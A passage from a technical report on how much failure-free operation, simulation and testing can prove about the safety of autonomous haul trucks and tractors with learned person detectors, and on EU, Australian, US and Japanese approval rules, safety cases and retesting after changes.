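Hawkins and colleagues list friction among the physical properties that are very difficult to simulate, and errors in it matter because slides were the most common type of autonomous incident in the British Columbia summaries. A planner trained in a simulator with slightly too much grip will learn to enter bends slightly too fast, and tests in the same simulator will not reveal the error. The maker should measure braking and cornering on wet and dry ramps, correct the simulator, and test the planner over the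 full range of measured grip.

Running the planner silently beside a human driver or an approved system is safer than giving it control, but the recordings show what the planner would have done at each moment, not what would have happened next. If it proposed a wider turn, the testers can't tell how an approaching water cart would have reacted. The maker eventually has to let the planner drive, first in a closed area without people and with a conventional protective layer switched on. The testers should record a planner failure each time that layer intervenes, even if the truck stopped far from anything.

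## Calculating how much failure-free operation proves a failure rate

A manufacturer will want to use its machines' failure-free operating hours as evidence that they are safe. Suppose dangerous failures happen independently, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of having none in T hours is then exp(−λT). If λ were 10⁻⁶, a fleet would have only a 5% chance of completing 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, so a clean record of that length is good evidence that λ is lower. This level of evidence is called 95% confidence, and it requires T to be at least ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ. For 99% confidence, T must be at least about 4.6/λ. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates both.

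| Rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% | Failure-free hours, 99% | Time for 100 machines at 6,000 hours a year (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 6 months |
| 10⁻⁶ (upper limit of PL d) | 3 million | 4.6 million | 5 years |
| 10⁻⁷ (upper limit of PL e) | 30 million | 46 million | 50 years |

A haul truck can work 6,000 hours a year, but a tractor may work only 1,000, so 100 tractors would need 30 years to reach 3 million hours.

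The 95% confidence means that a machine with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ or worse would pass the test at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that a machine that passed has a lower rate, which also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

People who quote these figures by SIL can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Annex D of IEC 61508-7, reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), uses the lowest failure rate in each SIL band. It therefore lists 30 million hours for SIL 2 at 95% confidence, although 3 million are enough to support the highest rate in the band. An assessor should ask which failure rate is being claimed, not just which SIL. The annex also lists fewer hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence than at 95%, which must be a misprint.

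### One failure, and the count of encounters

If the fleet has one dangerous failure, the condition becomes (1 + λT)·exp(−λT) = 0.05, which gives T of about 4.74/λ. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour then takes 4.74 million hours, which adds nearly three years of operation for the 100 trucks. Two failures raise the total to 6.3 million hours.

The maker has to decide in advance how many failures the test allows. If it plans to stop at 3 million hours but extends the test to 4.74 million after a failure, a machine with a failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁶ per hour gets two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. The extension also only makes sense if the maker leaves the software unchanged, which few makers would do after their tractor had driven at a person.

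The chance of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the miss rate. Setting this to 0.05 shows that 2,995 encounters without a miss support a miss rate below one in 1,000. Supporting the target of one in 20,000 from the earlier tractor example takes about 60,000 encounters without a miss. Five repeats of a track test without a miss rule out only miss rates above 45%.

Ladkin and Littlewood require software whose output depends only on its current input, but many detectors combine information from several frames. Counting encounters also helps here, because Ladkin and Littlewood allow an analyst to treat the whole sequence of inputs between two resets as a single input. An encounter can be such a sequence if the detector starts every encounter in the same state, which the maker would have to show.

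### Fortescue's 24.7 million kilometres

Burton reported that Fortescue's trucks had "safely" travelled more than 24.7 million kilometres by February 2019. At an assumed average of 25 km/h, this is about a million hours. If none of the events being counted occurred, the record supports a rate below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is three times the upper limit of PL d. If queues and loading reduced the average speed to 15 km/h, the same distance would take 1.6 million hours and support a rate below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

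The result also depends on which events count as dangerous failures. Including that month's reversing collision at Christmas Creek would raise the bound at 25 km/h to 4.8 × 10⁻⁶. Fortescue was fitting the system to another 100 trucks at the time, so the distance doesn't come from one fixed design.

If the event being counted is an injury, the calculation is very weak evidence about the safety function. In the invented mine described earlier, an unannounced person gets into a truck's path once in 10,000 hours, or 100 times in a million hours. If the detector never worked but 99 people in 100 got out of the way, the mine would still have a 37% chance of finishing the million hours without an injury. An injury rate combines exposure, detection and people's ability to escape, while the performance level applies only to dangerous failures of the function that should have stopped the truck.

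### Testing the assumptions

The data violate the assumption of independence more often than any other. Suppose a maker stages 3,000 encounters with 100 workers, 30 each, and the detector finds the worker every time. If misses depend mainly on who the person is and what they are wearing, the effective sample size is closer to 100 than to 3,000, and the result supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 3%.

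Fleet hours have a similar weakness. A hundred trucks can run for a total of 50,000 hours in June without encountering snow. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for about 35,000 hours before failing. A hundred copies would have run for 100 times as many hours in total, then all failed on the same day.

The calculation also requires *unchanged software*. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change, unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier data. If the 100-truck fleet receives an update every six months, each version runs for 300,000 hours, and its own record can support a failure rate no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour. After a small change to conventional code, an engineer may be able to show that the rest of the program behaves as before. This is much harder for a retrained network,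 because retraining can change its response to any image.

Ladkin and Littlewood consider conditions *representative* only if future inputs have the same distribution as past ones, "Not merely similar; but identical." They describe a developer that assured assessors its software did not depend on GPS at all. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

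No outdoor machine can literally meet the "identical" requirement, but the maker can at least divide its hours by operating condition. If 1% of a 3-million-hour record is in snow, those 30,000 hours support only a claim of 10⁻⁴ failures per hour in snow. A buyer whose mine has snow for half the year should base its decision on this rate, not on the rate for the whole record.

The last assumption is *complete detection of failures*. If people notice only one dangerous failure in ten, 3 million hours without a known failure support a true rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, not 10⁻⁶. For a machine-learned detector of people, the share of failures noticed is unknown and, given the gaps in the incident records, may be small. The maker could estimate it by running an independent set of sensors on part of the site. Without such a check, the record shows only that nobody noticed a failure, and this limitation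 probably matters more than a shortage of hours.

### The limits that Butler, Finelli, Littlewood and Strigini found

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long such testing would take for aircraft. They took a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. The first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear with ten copies on test, and about 114 years with 10,000.

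They also examined *reliability growth models*, which predict a repaired program's failure rate from the trend as developers find and fix bugs. For one experimental program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli's conclusion concerns failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, though many people cite their paper to dismiss statistical evidence altogether. They call the range from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ "moderate reliability", and that range includes PL d. Their argument does count against using operating hours alone to prove that a haul truck is well within PL e.

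Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from failure-free operation. In their model, the chance of running another t hours without failure after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A truck system with a million failure-free hours therefore has an even chance of completing the next million without failure. An even chance of completing a billion would require a billion failure-free hours first.

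Littlewood and Strigini also show that finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because testers find the frequent faults first. In test data from a command and control system, going from 40 failures to 130 took nearly 12 times as much running time but improved the estimated time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each appeared only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. The 100-truck fleet would meet a fault that rare about once in 73 years, but a program can contain a great many such faults. A repair may also add a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the repaired software for a long time.

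### Adding what the assessor already knows

An assessor usually starts with some opinion about the failure rate. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor expresses earlier evidence as a probability for every possible failure rate and combines it with the operating record. Nobody can justify so many probabilities, and the answer depends heavily on them when failures are rare. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a few. The assessor might state a probability θ that the rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The method then searches all the distributions that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

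With no failures in T hours, the least confidence that the rate is below p is

θ·exp(−εT) / [θ·exp(−εT) + (1 − θ)·exp(−pT)]

In the worst case, the machine either just meets its goal or has a failure rate just above the claimed limit, where a bad machine is hardest to tell from a good one.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to self-driving cars. The claim is that a car has no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers, and the goal is for it to be 100 times safer. The ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality for 95% confidence. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the goal needs 69 million, and one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. With the same formula, an assessor who is 90% sure that a truck's stopping function has a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour or lower could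 accept a claim of 10⁻⁶ after about 755,000 failure-free hours, instead of the 3 million that the ordinary calculation requires.

The saving depends entirely on the 90% prior. This could come from the maker's record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer with no prior opinion, having seen n successes in n attempts, should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90% this way, a maker needs eight comparable detectors that all met the goal, and proving 10⁻⁸ for any one of them would take some 300 million hours. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a simple safety channel without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. This is reasonable for a truck with a protective layer, but a network that decides alone whether to stop has no such channel, so a 90% prior for it would be little more than the maker's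 opinion of its own product.

After a failure, the conservative method can require far more miles than other methods. In another of their cases, with one fatality and a different claimed limit, an assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car meets the goal needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a standard Bayesian calculation that treats every rate as equally likely beforehand.

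Moving to a new site can require more miles than the first site did. Suppose the car has completed its 69 million miles in one city, and the assessor is 99% sure that it will be at least as safe in a second. It then needs another 19 million miles there. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million. This calculation sets no separate engineering goal for the second city and relies only on the assessor's belief that the car will be no less safe there. A mine that buys a truck proven elsewhere is in much the same position.

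Zhao and colleagues also calculate a less demanding case, intended for industrial and farm vehicles in restricted areas, where fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles can support a claim of one failure in 1,000 miles. At that rate, a tractor working at 10 km/h would have about six failures per 1,000 hours, roughly 6,000 times the limit for PL d, so the smaller mileage is of little use for a function that protects people.

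The records have to separate missed people from needless stops. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) compares logs that record only "a failure" with logs that give its type. The two lead to the same conclusion when there are no failures, but can lead to very different ones after a single failure. If the log gives no type, an assessor can recover the lost confidence with a finite amount of further failure-free operation, but only because the log omits whether the failure was a missed detection. If the log shows a missed detection and the assessor has assumed a minimum only for the total error rate, the worst case includes the possibility that a good detector never misses anyone. A single miss then rules out a good detector, and confidence falls permanently to zero. The assessor can avoid this by justifying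 a small minimum rate for each type of error.

The assumption that test results are independent remains a problem for these methods, though *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends them to tests whose results may depend on one another.

### "Proven in use" under IEC 61508

A maker may want to use a component that it knows well but that nobody has assessed under IEC 61508. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) explains that the standards allow this only if the component is *proven in use*. The automation supplier Omron lists conditions from the hardware part of the standard:

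- The claimed failure rate has a sufficient statistical basis.
- The collection of failure data is adequate.
- The assessment takes account of the component's complexity and novelty, and of the consequences of a failure.
- If the new conditions of use differ from the old, analysis and testing show that hidden systematic faults are unlikely enough for the required SIL.

For existing software, IEC (2016) published a separate specification, TS 61508-3-1, which covers claims for safety functions at SIL 1 or SIL 2.

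The condition on differences matters most for learned components. Suppose a maker has 5 million failure-free hours for a person detector on haul trucks and wants to put it on a dozer. The camera is lower, the blade hides part of the view, and people approach from different directions. The maker would have to show by analysis and testing that the network has no serious hidden weakness in these conditions, but it had hoped to use the 5 million hours in place of that evidence.

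*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) gives an invented example of how a proven-in-use claim can fail. A supplier has half a million failure-free hours for a temperature sensor, more than enough to support SIL 1. A new customer's plant regularly reaches extremes that the earlier plants reached only briefly before shutting down. The sensor also has new supporting chips, which report errors more often in those conditions. The errors overflow a small log, and the software crashes about every two weeks, although SIL 1 allows one dangerous failure in more than ten years. The assessor had accepted the two uses as "sufficiently similar", which was all that the 2010 software part of IEC 61508 required.

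Besides operating history, IEC 61508-3 recommends *probabilistic testing*, in which testers choose inputs at random in realistic proportions. According to Daniels and Tudor, it is "highly recommended" for validating software at SIL 4. The recommendation is strongest at that level, but the test is also least feasible there because Annex D lists 3 billion failure-free hours. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, probabilistic testing could be useful for a detector that its maker can run on recorded encounters.

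*Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a 2013 message to a system safety mailing list, reports that most people in the discussion thought it implausible that companies would have enough data, or good enough data, even for SIL 2. The largest fleets now run enough hours. EACON's 2,000 trucks would collect 3 million hours every three months if each ran 6,000 hours a year. The quality of the data is still in doubt, because those hours count only if the software stayed the same and someone would have noticed the failures.

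### Simulation, accelerated testing and near misses

The simplest way to speed up testing is to stage encounters instead of waiting for them. If somebody crosses a tractor's path once every 100 hours, 30,000 encounters take 3 million hours of ordinary work. A team that stages 100 a day needs 300 days. This is valid if the staged encounters are as varied and difficult as real ones, but it tests only the response to people. A fault that appears after weeks of continuous running would need a separate test.

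Butler and Finelli's calculations support this approach. A system that receives one input a month, each of which takes a tenth of a second to test, could be shown to meet even their aircraft requirement in about 16 days of testing. Testers can't speed up flight controls this way, because they receive ten or more inputs a second. Protecting people from a driverless machine is closer to the monthly case if each encounter with a person counts as one input, though staging an encounter takes minutes. Butler and Finelli also warn that checking each answer often takes longer than running the test.

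Simulation removes most of the limit on how many hours can be tested. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but argue that the main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers can be trusted. If the simulator models dust wrongly, running it for a billion hours doesn't correct the error. Zhao and colleagues use failure-free simulation to strengthen the prior belief θ, which seems the right use for it. A maker shouldn't add simulated hours to real ones as if they were equal.

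*Importance sampling* makes simulation more efficient by running dangerous situations more often than they occur in real operation and then correcting for this. If the simulator produces thick fog 50 times as often as the mine has it, the analyst counts each failure in fog as one-fiftieth of a failure. The method works well if the real frequency of fog is known. If the analyst underestimates it by a factor of ten, the fog-related part of the estimated failure rate is ten times too low.

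Near misses are more common than injuries, so they show sooner whether a site is becoming less safe. To predict injuries from them, an analyst needs the ratio of injuries to near misses. Suppose a mine has 200 near misses and one injury. The observed ratio is one in 200, but with only one injury, the true ratio could be nearly five times that at 95% confidence. The ratio may also change with the next software version.

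Even deciding what counts as a near miss can be difficult. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary. An analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without it, including how the other driver would have reacted. Zhao and colleagues object for related reasons to basing safety claims on a fall in the rate at which human drivers take over from self-driving cars, though they think the trend is useful for planning a test programme. A mine could likewise use the trend in its remote stops to plan tests but not to support safety claims, since the number may fall because the trucks have improved or because people in the pit have stopped pressing the button.

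## Getting approval to operate and keeping it after changes

A manufacturer with good test results still needs somebody to accept them. Who that is depends on the country and the kind of machine.

| Machine and place | Who decides before sale | Who decides before work starts |
|---|---|---|
| Machine other than a tractor, European Union | The manufacturer, plus an outside body for some products | The employer, under national law |
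| Haul truck, Western Australia or New South Wales | The manufacturer | The mine operator |
| Haul truck, Queensland coal mine | The manufacturer | The mine operator and its site senior executive |
| Haul truck, US surface mine | The manufacturer | The mine operator |

Government inspectors are not in this table because they don't normally approve a machine in advance. They mostly act later, and can order changes or stop a machine.

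### What the EU requires of a driverless machine

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Piovaccari and colleagues describe it as the first European law to include "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning machines that perform their essential safety functions without an operator constantly involved.

Such a machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, or carry devices meant to detect people, domestic animals and obstacles. It must do both if the risk assessment shows a need. The Regulation sets no miss rate, distance or test for detection. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. No trained network can meet that requirement literally, but where the state of the art puts an objective out of reach, the Regulation requires the manufacturer to come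 as close to it as possible. An assessor would therefore have to judge whether the manufacturer could have fitted a better detector.

The rules on remote supervision are more specific. A supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see its movement and working area, directly or on a screen, while doing so. The machine must not operate while the supervisory function is inactive. Remote reviewers who restart a machine after looking at pictures of the obstacle ahead would also need to see the area around its tool. These rules apply "where relevant", and *The new machinery regulation is published*, from the European farm machinery industry group CEMA, describes the supervisor as a possibility. Manufacturers and authorities may well disagree about when a supervisor is compulsory.

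The restart rules go further than those in ISO 17757. Losing or regaining a communication link must not create a hazard, and a machine may restart automatically only if this doesn't endanger anyone. Under these rules, it would be hard to defend the trucks that drove off as workers boarded them.

Most farm tractors are exempt from the Machinery Regulation because they have their own approval law, Regulation 167/2013. According to Piovaccari and colleagues, that law doesn't address autonomous vehicles. It covers tractors designed to reach at least 6 km/h, so a slower field robot has to meet the Machinery Regulation's new requirements for autonomous machines, while a faster driverless tractor doing the same job may not have to. Machinery mounted on a tractor is still covered by the Machinery Regulation.

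### Who examines the machine

For most machinery, the manufacturer does the assessment and signs the declaration itself. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions. For products in Part A, the manufacturer must use a *notified body*, an organisation that an EU country has designated to do such assessments. For products in Part B, the manufacturer can do the assessment itself if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, it must use a notified body.

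Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also includes safety systems of this kind that a manufacturer builds into its own machine, but the notified body then examines only the system. The notified body could approve a dozer's person detector without assessing the dozer's brakes, so a buyer should check what the certificate covers.

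Certificates issued under the old Directive remain valid until they expire, but the machines must still meet any new requirements that apply to them. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), a manufacturer can obtain a supplementary certificate that covers only AI safety.

Importers also have duties, and a company that imports a Chinese haul truck into the EU and sells it under its own name takes on all of the manufacturer's obligations.

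### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

Most manufacturers train a network, freeze it and then sell it. The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", as the testing and certification company Intertek (2025) points out, so it is unclear whether Part A covers a frozen network.

Intertek thinks even a network frozen after training probably counts as self-evolving, because the evolution happens during training and appears in operation. Piovaccari and colleagues also place machines with machine-learning capabilities in Part A, but they don't discuss frozen networks.

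The Regulation's wording better fits a narrower reading. If all machine learning were self-evolving, the phrase "self-evolving" would add nothing. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats machine learning and self-evolution as separate properties. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to assess hazards from a machine's "intended evolution" that are foreseeable when it goes on the market, which suggests that "evolution" means changes after sale. A network that engineers retrain and send out as an update doesn't evolve by itself.

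The purpose of Part A supports the broad reading. The European Union puts a product that poses a serious risk there if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or existing risk assessment methods leave some uncertainty. Both are true of a person detector with frozen weights.

The question matters most for manufacturers that develop their own detectors. A frozen detector sold separately would still fall under Part B, as a protective device that detects people. It would need a notified body anyway, because existing standards probably don't cover everything relevant to a learned detector. Part B has no matching entry for a detector that a manufacturer builds into its own dozer, so on the narrow reading the manufacturer could approve that detector without a notified body.

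An official answer may take some time. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* mentioned a "wide variety of positions" among the experts drafting the official guide's chapter on AI safety functions. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article from the machinery-safety software company IBF Solutions, reported in November that the group had not yet fully approved the chapter. The official guide won't be legally binding in any case.

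The narrow reading is probably correct on the wording, but a cautious manufacturer would still approach a notified body. If the broad reading is wrong, the manufacturer has paid for an unnecessary examination. If it relies on the narrow reading and a court disagrees, it has sold machines without a compulsory assessment, and authorities could order them off the market.

### The AI Act after July 2026

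The EU's AI Act would originally have applied directly to machinery. In July 2026 the EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved machinery to a list of products regulated mostly through their own legislation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, concludes that the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

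The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, and on matters such as data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Until then, a learned detector has to meet only the existing machinery requirements. Once the new requirements apply, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show compliance until machinery has its own standards. EU countries may also permit real-world testing of such systems under national rules, but they must first notify the Commission of those rules.

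The new requirements will cover only "high-risk" AI. Broadly, a safety component counts as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment. If a frozen detector in a dozer doesn't need assessment by a notified body, it probably won't have to meet the 2028 requirements either. The meaning of "self-evolving" could therefore determine whether the law sets any standard for the detector's training data.

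### Australia, the United States and Japan

In Western Australia and New South Wales, mine operators must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable and run a documented safety management system. The 2015 Western Australian code of practice and the 2020 New South Wales guideline give guidance on doing this for autonomous machines. Neither document is a licence to operate, and operators may take other precautions that are at least as effective. An operator that ignores the guidance and has no good alternative will find it hard to defend itself after an accident.

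Under Queensland's separate law for coal mines, the operator appoints a *site senior executive*, who must develop and implement a safety and health management system that keeps risk at an acceptable level. The executive can't rely on the manufacturer's certificate alone, because it doesn't cover the mine's roads, radio coverage or staffing.

The Global Mining Guidelines Group, an industry body, published a guideline on introducing autonomous systems in 2019. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think this guideline, the two state documents and ISO 17757 all contain too little on how people and technology work together. They want mines to require a plan from each supplier covering staffing, personnel, training, human factors engineering, safety and health. An assessor could use the plan to check, for example, whether one controller can look after 25 trucks in heavy rain.

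The US Mine Safety and Health Administration doesn't approve autonomous haul trucks before a surface mine uses them. A rule it adopted in December 2023 requires mines to have a written safety program for surface mobile equipment. The program must cover how the mine identifies hazards, maintains equipment, evaluates new technology and trains miners. The mine must review the program at least once a year and whenever equipment changes or somebody is injured. No federal agency approves driverless tractors before sale, though states can have their own rules, as California does.

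Japan's research organisation NARO has unusually concrete tests for farm machines, which Piovaccari and colleagues list. For tractors that work with a supervisor in or near the field, testers check obstacle detection, the manual mode, the lights or displays that show the tractor's state, and its response to a communication failure. They also run the tractor autonomously in a field of at least 1,000 square metres. A test of whether it detects someone before it starts moving is optional, but should probably be compulsory given how many of the mining incidents involved restarts. For rice transplanters, the required test is whether the machine stays inside the ridges around the paddy, and the obstacle detection test is optional.

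### A small safety case

Whoever decides whether to approve a machine needs the evidence in a form they can check. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, is the best-known guide to what a safety case should contain. Its developers mainly had road vehicles in mind, but a tractor or truck maker can use it too. The maker has to state its claims, argue for each one, attach evidence and have someone independent assess the result. The standard lists topics the argument must cover, including machine learning, sensor faults, maintenance and the behaviour of bystanders. It doesn't set a permitted miss rate or prescribe particular tests, so the maker has to justify its own targets.

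This is a much-shortened safety case for a hypothetical tractor that relies on a neural network to detect people. The maker wants to show that the tractor is acceptably safe when tilling bare ground in daylight at up to 10 km/h.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody enters the tractor's path at most once in 100 hours | A season of recordings from independent cameras on typical farms | A field with a public footpath |
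| The network misses at most one person in 20,000 at 7 metres | About 60,000 varied encounters without a miss | Nearly all the encounters involving the same few people |
| The tractor stops in time after a detection | Braking tests on the steepest and softest permitted ground | A heavier tool than the maker tested |
| The tractor stops before it gets too dark | Tests at dusk with a separate light meter | A setting that lets the farmer switch off the limit |
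| The tractor doesn't restart near a person | Tests with someone kneeling in each blind spot | A reviewer who can't see the tool |
| The tractor runs the software that the maker tested | A version record read from the tractor | An update since the tests |

Together, the first two claims imply one missed encounter every 2 million hours, half the PL d limit. If people actually enter the path once every 10 hours, the tractor misses one person every 200,000 hours, five times the limit, even though the network performs as the maker claimed. The maker should therefore tell farmers which fields the safety case covers.

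UL 4600 also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim still holds in use. For the first claim, the maker could count how many times the tractor detects someone per 100 hours. The count would be slightly low because the tractor would miss some people, but a sharp rise would still be a useful warning.

### Commissioning the site and training people

The site's managers need to repeat some of the manufacturer's tests under their own conditions. The Machinery Regulation helps with this in the EU, because manufacturers must make it possible for users to test safety functions, where applicable, and supply the special equipment and test procedures needed. For a haul truck, a sensible order would be:

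1. Drive every road in a manned vehicle and compare the signs, edges and intersections with the map in the control system.
2. Test braking on the mine's own ramps, wet and dry, with the truck empty and loaded.
3. Cut and restore the radio link while a dummy stands where a worker might board, and check that the truck stays still.
4. Run the learned component without letting it control the truck, and compare its output with an independent record.
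5. Run one truck in a closed area, then several, and admit manned vehicles last.

The mine should decide beforehand which results would stop it from moving to the next step. Otherwise, a manager with idle trucks and a production target may be tempted to explain away a bad result.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues expect people to need more training than they did for their previous roles, and to need it again whenever the system changes. After two trucks drove off as workers were boarding them, DMIRS told mines to train and assess workers, then observe them doing the task. It also told mines to make sure people in the field can recognise when a truck is in a state in which they may approach it. The contributing causes it listed included staff being able to override functions designed as critical safety controls, and earlier communication faults that may have made operators less alert to danger.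 Training should therefore include practice in working out why a truck has stopped. The mine should also limit who can use an override and assess the risk before anyone uses one.

### Reporting incidents and watching for drift

A mine needs more information than the law requires it to report. British Columbia requires mines to report dangerous near misses, but the US federal definition of a reportable mine accident has no general category for them. So a US mine could go years without having to report that its trucks keep braking late for light vehicles.

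The Machinery Regulation requires machines to keep a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. Manufacturers keep these records only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies. The Regulation doesn't entitle a quarry owner to see them, so the purchase contract should give the owner access.

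Drift is difficult to measure directly because nobody counts the people a detector misses. Detection distance can give an earlier warning. Suppose a tractor needs 7 metres to stop, and the average distance at which it first detects people falls from 14 metres in spring to 9 metres in autumn. The average is still long enough, but the tractor probably already detects some people at less than 7 metres. The maker could decide in advance to suspend work in any conditions where this happens. The maker would also need independent sensors on a few farms to find people whom the network never detects.

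### Changes that reopen the approval

Each change affects particular claims in the safety case, which tell the assessor what to test again.

| Change | What it can affect | Minimum new work |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the network | Detection of anyone, including people it used to detect | The whole detection test, on the new frozen version |
| A new camera | Image quality, delay and blind spots | New recordings, then detection, stopping and restart tests |
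| A new pit | Slopes, dust, radio coverage and traffic | A new hazard review and site commissioning |
| A new crop | How often plants hide people | New operating limits and detection tests in that crop |
| A higher speed limit | Stopping distance and the detection distance needed | New calculations, then detection and braking tests at the higher speed |

If the tractor's speed limit rises from 10 to 14 km/h while the 0.8-second delay and the braking stay the same, the tractor and a person walking towards it together cover about 9 metres before the tractor stops, up from 6.3 metres. The network has not changed, but evidence that it detects people at 7 metres no longer supports the safety case.

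EU law has its own threshold, *substantial modification*. This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that makes certain extra protective measures necessary, such as a new protective device that requires changes to the safety control system. A mine that makes such a change legally becomes the manufacturer and must assess and declare the machine's conformity itself. A retrained network that misses more people might not meet the definition, especially if the manufacturer had planned the update, so the mine can't use the definition to decide whether to retest. If a notified body has certified the detector, the manufacturer must also tell that body about changes that could affect conformity.

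### Regression testing or full reassessment

*Regression testing* means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that everything still works. It is enough if the claims and operating conditions stay the same and an engineer can show which parts of the machine the change could affect. Correcting a spelling mistake on a supervisor's screen requires very little retesting, but introducing a new crop requires a reassessment that starts with the hazards, because the old tests may not cover the relevant ones.

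After retraining the network, the maker has to repeat the whole detection test, but not the braking test if the network's delay, the brakes and the machine's speed are unchanged.

If the camera and its position stay the same, a maker that recorded its 60,000 encounters can test each new version on the recordings and save the cost of staging the encounters again. But the maker can't keep testing versions until one passes. If ten versions that should fail each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The maker should limit the number of attempts and regularly add encounters that no earlier version has been tested on.

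The assessor should also compare the old and new versions encounter by encounter, because an update can miss fewer people overall and still miss some whom the old version detected. Suppose the old network missed 20 people in a set of difficult scenes and the new one misses 12, but nine of those 12 are crouching workers whom the old network detected. The update would make the machine more dangerous in a vineyard where people crouch all day.

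### When the supplier discloses little

A mine may receive a software update for its autonomous trucks described only as "improved performance in dust". The trucks might then stop less often because the software recognises dust better, or because it now ignores weak laser returns, including some from people. Production would rise by the same amount in either case, so the mine could not tell from production figures which had happened.

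The mine can run its own limited tests of the truck. About 300 varied encounters without a miss support a miss rate below one in 100. That may be nearly enough for a truck in a mine with excellent access control, but 300 encounters are far too few for a tractor that can miss no more than one person in 20,000. Only the supplier has enough recordings to test for a miss rate that low.

Suppliers have reasons to keep details secret, because test results can reveal a design to competitors and a published list of weaknesses could help an attacker. An independent assessor can largely avoid these risks by examining the details in confidence and giving the mine a summary. The summary should at least identify the old and new versions, what changed, the results for each operating condition and any kind of person the new version detects less well than the old one.

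In Western Australia and New South Wales, designers, manufacturers and suppliers of equipment must provide adequate information about the conditions for using it safely and the results of the tests needed to show that it is safe. How much detail this requires for a neural network is debatable, so a mine should put its requirements in the purchase contract, because it will have little bargaining power after buying the trucks.

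The contract should also let the mine delay an update and return to the previous version. Delay is risky if the update corrects a dangerous fault, so the supplier should say whether it does. The mine can then slow its trucks or keep people out while it tests the new version.

### When an assessor should refuse

An assessor should refuse approval if any of these is true:

- A network is the only protection for people, and nobody has set a limit on missed encounters.
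- The certificate covers a computer or sensor, but nobody has assessed the complete stopping function.
- The developers trained the network on the data they used to verify it.
- The machine runs a different software version from the one in the test report.
- The machine can enter conditions that nobody tested, such as darkness or tall crops, without stopping.
- A stopped machine can restart without a reliable check that nobody is near it.
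- The supplier can change the safety software without the site's agreement.

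## Whether regulators should accept statistics in place of deterministic assurance

Regulators have to decide what evidence the rules should accept. People who work on driverless machines hold roughly three views. Some would keep deterministic assurance for every function that protects people. Others would accept a machine once its measured performance is better than a human operator's. A third group would let statistics support a learned component only if the safety case also includes conventional protection. Few of the people named below put their views in exactly these terms, so matching them to a position is partly inference.

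### Keeping deterministic assurance for every protective function

Lundteigen comes closest to the strict view, interpreting the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not allowing artificial intelligence in a safety function. This interpretation is not advice to governments, but a regulator who enforced the standard that way would be adopting the strict view.

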